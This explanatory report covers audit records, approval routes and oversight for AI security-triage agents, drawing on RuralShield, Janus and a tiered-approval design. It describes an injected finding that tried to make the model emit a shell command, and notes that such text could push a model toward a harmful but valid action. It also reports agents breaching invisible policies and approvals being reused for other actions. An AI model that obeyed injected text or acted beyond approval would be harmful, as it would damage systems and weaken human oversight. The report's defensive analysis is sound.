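A correct rule can still fail if the system applying it lacks the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested office agents on ordinary requests that broke company policy for reasons the agents couldn't see. In one case, a user asked the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but the folder also held a pay document restricted to managers and personnel staff, and nothing in the file's name showed the restriction. Five models each broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. A checker with access to the company's records on documents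 and people judged 93% of all cases correctly, compared with 69% for one that examined only the content.

An always-escalate rule for administrator accounts has the same weakness, because it doesn't fire for an administrator who is missing from the directory. Yu and colleagues prefer rules that block an action until the required fact is present. In triage, such a rule would stop the agent from closing an alert unless the directory lists the account as an ordinary one.

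## RuralShield: separate records for advice, approval and action in AWS

A team may not discover a triage agent's mistake for months, and must then rely on the system's records alone to work out what happened. In *RuralShield*, Ullah and Ahmed (2026) describe a cloud system for small healthcare providers that keeps separate records of the model's advice, the route chosen by code, the human approval and the resulting change. They tested it on very few cases, but the design shows in detail how a team can make a triage decision traceable.

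### One finding, from advice to rollback

The AWS experiment used invented findings and a disposable Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on request. One finding contained text meant to imitate an attacker's, which asked for a shell command and a confidence of 2.0. It was the only finding assessed by the model that went through every step:

1. The model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reads the finding and fills in a form. The fields are an explanation, the effect on patient safety, possible data exposure, a confidence, a recommended playbook and next steps.
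2. Code checks the form and rejects unknown fields, unlisted playbooks and impossible confidence values. The shell command and the confidence of 2.0 would both have failed this check. The model instead recommended quarantining the function, with a confidence of 0.64.
3. Code picks the target from the finding's structured data and chooses a route, in this case a request for approval.
4. An operator gets an email with signed links to approve or deny the action, which normally expire after 15 minutes. Opening a link only displays a form that the operator must submit, so a mail scanner that follows links can't approve anything by accident.
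5. Before changing anything, code checks the approval, the target's identity, its protection tags and its current setting. It then cuts the number of copies of the function that may run at once from one to zero, which stops it.
6. Separate code restores the old setting and reads it back to confirm.

The second check is needed because the situation can change while the request waits. Someone may have marked the function as protected or already stopped it.

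### The routing rule

In simplified form, the rule in step 3 is:

```
if (is_threat and playbook_is_actionable
        and target_exists and not target_is_protected):
    route = "APPROVAL"
else:
    route = "NOTIFY"
```

| Condition | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| The finding is a threat | Not stated, and the model's form has no field for it |
| The playbook is actionable | The model recommends a playbook, and code knows which ones are actions |
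| A compatible target exists | Code, from the finding's structured data |
| The target is unprotected | Code, from tags on the resource |

The model can prevent an approval request by recommending the playbook "escalate only", but it can't change anything without a person's approval. RuralShield records the model's confidence but doesn't use it to choose the route. That was fortunate in these tests, because a cut-off of 0.9 would have blocked both recommendations to act, which had confidences of 0.64 and 0.42.

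Both of those recommendations came from findings with attacker-written text. The matching findings without such text led to "escalate only". Each case ran once, so the difference may be chance. But the form check only limits the model to valid answers, so text in a finding could still lead it to choose a valid but harmful playbook. An attacker who wanted to stop a hospital's software might try to make RuralShield propose doing so, and the approver would then be the main defence.

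### What eight model requests can show

The experiment included eight model requests, six to assess findings and two to write weekly summaries. Four ran on a desktop computer, where the test ended once code had chosen a route. The other four ran through the AWS workflow. Five scripted runs, which used fixed assessments instead of a model, also went through that workflow and covered a notification, an approval, a denial, an expired request and a model error.

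All nine AWS workflows finished as intended. Two stopped the function, one based on a scripted assessment and one on the model's recommendation, and both restored it afterwards. CloudTrail, AWS's log of management requests, recorded all four changes. This is better evidence than RuralShield's own records alone, because the workflow doesn't write the CloudTrail log.

The results show that the path works, but they don't measure error rates. Even if all six assessments were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 39%, at 95% confidence. The paper's figure of nearly a million successful requests comes from a separate test of a patient-record application that used no AI.

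Both routes end with a message to a person, so RuralShield closes no alert automatically. It therefore can't miss an attack by closing a real alert, although an operator can still overlook a message. It also doesn't reduce false escalations, so if 980 of 1,000 findings were harmless, the operator would get 980 unnecessary messages. This matters for small healthcare providers, which Ullah and Ahmed chose as their users because these providers have few security specialists.

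The 15-minute limit is another problem for a small team. If nobody answers in time, which could easily happen at night, the workflow ends without containing the threat. That is safe for the hospital's software but leaves an intruder active.

### What a reviewer needs months later

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, propose testing an agent's records by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from them alone. None of the trading-agent studies they surveyed recorded everything this requires. A triage agent's records need at least the eight items below. The last column shows how far the records described for RuralShield provide them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does.

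| Item | Why a reviewer needs it | In RuralShield |
|---|---|---|
| Input | To see what evidence the model had | Stored, with a hash |
| Model version | To tell whether an update changed the answers | Only the name "gpt-6-luna" |
| Prompt version | To rule out a change of instructions | The request is stored |
| Verdict | To see the model's answer before any rule | Stored as the assessment |
| Policy version | To rerun the rules in force at the time | Hashes identify the deployed code |
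| Rule that fired | To find the reason for the decision | The route is stored, but the paper describes no field for the reason |
| Final decision | To compare it with the verdict | Stored |
| Human action | To see who approved or overruled it, and when | Stored, but the link doesn't identify the person |

The model's name is not enough because a provider can put a newer model behind the same name. Ren and colleagues point out that a firm may therefore be running a different model from the one it tested.

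The missing reason matters because "NOTIFY" can mean four things: the finding may not be a threat, the model may have recommended no action, the target may not exist, or the target may be protected. A wrong tag and a wrong recommendation would look the same in a log that held only the route.

The approval record has a similar gap. Anyone with the signed link can use it, so if the operator forwards the email, the record shows that somebody approved the action but not who. In the timeout test, an expired request stayed "pending", so a reviewer also has to check the expiry time to tell whether a request is still open.

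A team should decide in advance which questions its records must answer. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a claim is auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records it requires and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. "Our triage agent is safe" fails this test, but "Every alert about an administrator account in March reached an analyst, as policy version 31 requires" can pass it. If the records for two days in March are missing and the rest show no violation, that claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing records.

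### Was the model wrong, or the rule?

Suppose an investigator learns in spring that a thief had used the Lisbon developer's AWS key in the autumn. The system had closed the alert, and this invented entry is in the log:

```
alert:     A-48213, second access key requested at 03:00
input:     snapshot 77
model:     triage-model-2026-09-14
prompt:    v12
verdict:   malicious, confidence 0.85
policy:    v31
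rules:     R4 (administrator account): no match
           R9 (planned key replacement): match, close
decision:  close
human:     none
```

The model's verdict was correct, but rule R9 overruled it, so a better model would not have helped. R9 closes alerts about new keys on days when the company plans to replace old ones. If the verdict had been "benign" and R9 had not matched, the error would have come from the model.

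The saved input can change that conclusion. If the calendar still listed a cancelled key replacement, R9 worked as written but used outdated data. If a model closed an alert after the query for the laptop's location failed, the team should fix the query first. Without the saved input, the investigator might rewrite a sound rule or replace a sound model.

The fields also save the investigator from searching a long transcript for the cause, a task that is hard to automate. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

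### Why the model's explanation isn't proof

Most triage agents also write an explanation of their verdict. The explanation helps an analyst find the relevant evidence, but it doesn't prove what caused the decision. Ren and colleagues describe such reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record". The model generates the explanation as text, like the rest of its answer, so it may not name the evidence that influenced the verdict.

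One test is to rerun the model without one piece of evidence. Suppose it judged the Lisbon alert benign and explained that the developer was at a conference in Toronto. The team can remove the travel calendar from the saved input and ask for a new verdict. If the verdict changes to "malicious", the calendar probably mattered. If it stays "benign", the explanation may be wrong, or the hotel's address may have been enough on its own.

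The team should run both versions several times, because a model can give different verdicts on the same input, as Gemini 4 did in Canale's simulation. The test also needs the same model and prompt, so nobody can run it once the provider has retired the model.

### Checking a decision without the model

As with SOCpilot's verifier, a reviewer can recheck decisions made by fixed rules without running the model, provided the log holds every fact the rules used. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system built on this principle for agents that make payments. The system logs the model's proposal, any human approval and the decision before it releases the payment. The code that decides reads only the log, so an auditor can repeat its decisions on another computer. Checking a log of 100 million events took just over four minutes.

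Each entry in Janus also includes a hash that depends on the previous entry, so the auditor can detect whether someone has changed or deleted an old entry. This doesn't protect against someone with the log's signing key, because they could write a different but consistent history.

*Brain API* (2026) describes another full decision record and compares it with a plain log of each proposal and whether the system admitted it. The full record contained the answers to all six questions an auditor might ask, and the plain log contained the answers to two. The developers chose the questions, including two about rejected alternatives, which a plain log never contains. More usefully, the full record was enough to work out all ten tested decisions again without the original system or its policies.

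Arslan found that Janus, despite its careful log, could apply a person's approval of one proposal to another, so an approval for 100 could release a payment of 1,000,000. Janus had passed its own audit because the audit checked each decision separately, and each looked valid. In a security team, the same fault could let an approval to isolate one laptop be used to shut down a server. RuralShield reduces this risk by tying each approval to one request and checking the target again before it acts.

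A consistent log can also contain a wrong fact. In two stress tests, Arslan replaced the model's loan decisions with automatic approval. Janus blocked all 41 loans whose recorded amount was over the limit, but it paid seven others for which the model had recorded a smaller amount than the applicant requested. CORTEX's file-access prompt has the same weakness, because the model has to extract the risk score from the alert.

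### Three approval tiers

RuralShield requests approval before every change. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) instead propose three tiers for security teams in the financial sector. "Organization-scoped" means the agent acts with the organisation's authority, even when a single analyst uses it. Code attaches a list of permitted data and tools to every task and blocks any request outside that list.

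| Tier | Actions | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage, lookups, summaries and other reversible steps | Nothing |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment, draft notices to regulators | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Severe or hard-to-reverse actions, and those that affect customers or bind the firm legally | A named person's approval and a recorded reason |

In the paper's example, an email that appears to come from a client asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the finding as medium severity with a confidence of 0.71 and recommends holding the payment. That puts it in tier 2, so the workflow stops until an analyst signs.

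Code chooses the route in RuralShield, but here the main agent chooses the tier. It considers the kind of action, the severity, its own confidence and whether the action is reversible, then logs its reasons. If the agent wrongly puts an action in tier 1, the action needs no human approval. The logged reasons have the same weakness as any other model explanation.

The planned tests reflect this difference. To pass, the system must refuse 100% of requests outside an agent's permissions, but its choice of tier needs an average F1 score of only 0.9. Fatouros and colleagues haven't run these tests yet. A team could make the tiers more reliable by having code set a minimum tier for each action, such as tier 2 for isolating a machine, which the agent could raise but not lower.

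The tiers may also do little to prevent missed attacks. Triage is in tier 1, and the paper doesn't list closing an alert separately. Closing might count as reversible, although people might never look at a closed alert again. A team that adopted the tiers would need to decide explicitly which alerts the agent may close.

The log records every prompt, search, tool call, model call, finding, human decision and refused request. It is append-only, so a correction is a new entry that points to the old one. Fatouros and colleagues don't describe a hash chain like the one in Janus, so the log's reliability would depend on who can edit the underlying storage.

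Where possible, the system stores references to sensitive evidence rather than copies, to limit the exposure of personal data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that records hold enough for an audit but no more than privacy allows. However, a reference is only useful while the evidence still exists. GuardDuty keeps suppressed findings for only 90 days, so a reviewer six months later could find a complete log entry that refers to deleted evidence. The team needs to keep the evidence for at least as long as it expects to answer questions about the decision.

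### What the law requires

Fatouros and colleagues link their tiers directly to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, and to the audit trail expected under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Both laws support the general aims but don't require this design.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy. Approval tiers could be one way to meet these requirements, but the article doesn't mention them.

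Many triage agents probably fall outside the high-risk category for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example of an out-of-scope system that monitors an energy grid's networks for cyber threats and alerts security staff. An agent that can also shut down equipment is less like that example, and other high-risk categories might apply to some systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements for high-risk uses of this kind start to apply on 2 December 2027.

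Article 12 of the Act deals more directly with audit records. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but it lists no specific fields for most of them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because failures often arise in delegation and oversight. A useful log of an approval would also show what evidence the approver saw, because without it a careful approval and a hasty one produce the same entry.

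DORA, a European Union law, applies to financial firms whether or not their AI agents are classed as high-risk. Article 17 requires firms to record all computer-related incidents and significant cyber threats, classify incidents and document their root causes. It doesn't mention AI or append-only logs. If an agent wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, that attack may never enter the incident record.

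The European Union's technical standards under DORA fill some of that gap. They require a firm to log enough about every anomaly it detects to identify when the anomaly happened, when the firm detected it and what type it was. That probably includes many alerts that an agent later closes. But these records don't explain why the agent closed an alert, so a firm couldn't use them alone to tell whether the verdict or the rule was wrong.

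Other parts of the standards are relevant to the missing items. Firms must protect their logs against tampering and deletion. They must also document changes to software and security settings, and a new version of the escalation policy would probably count as one. They must always be able to identify which user performed an action. RuralShield is meant for healthcare, so DORA doesn't apply to it, but a bank that copied its approval links would probably have to add a personal login.
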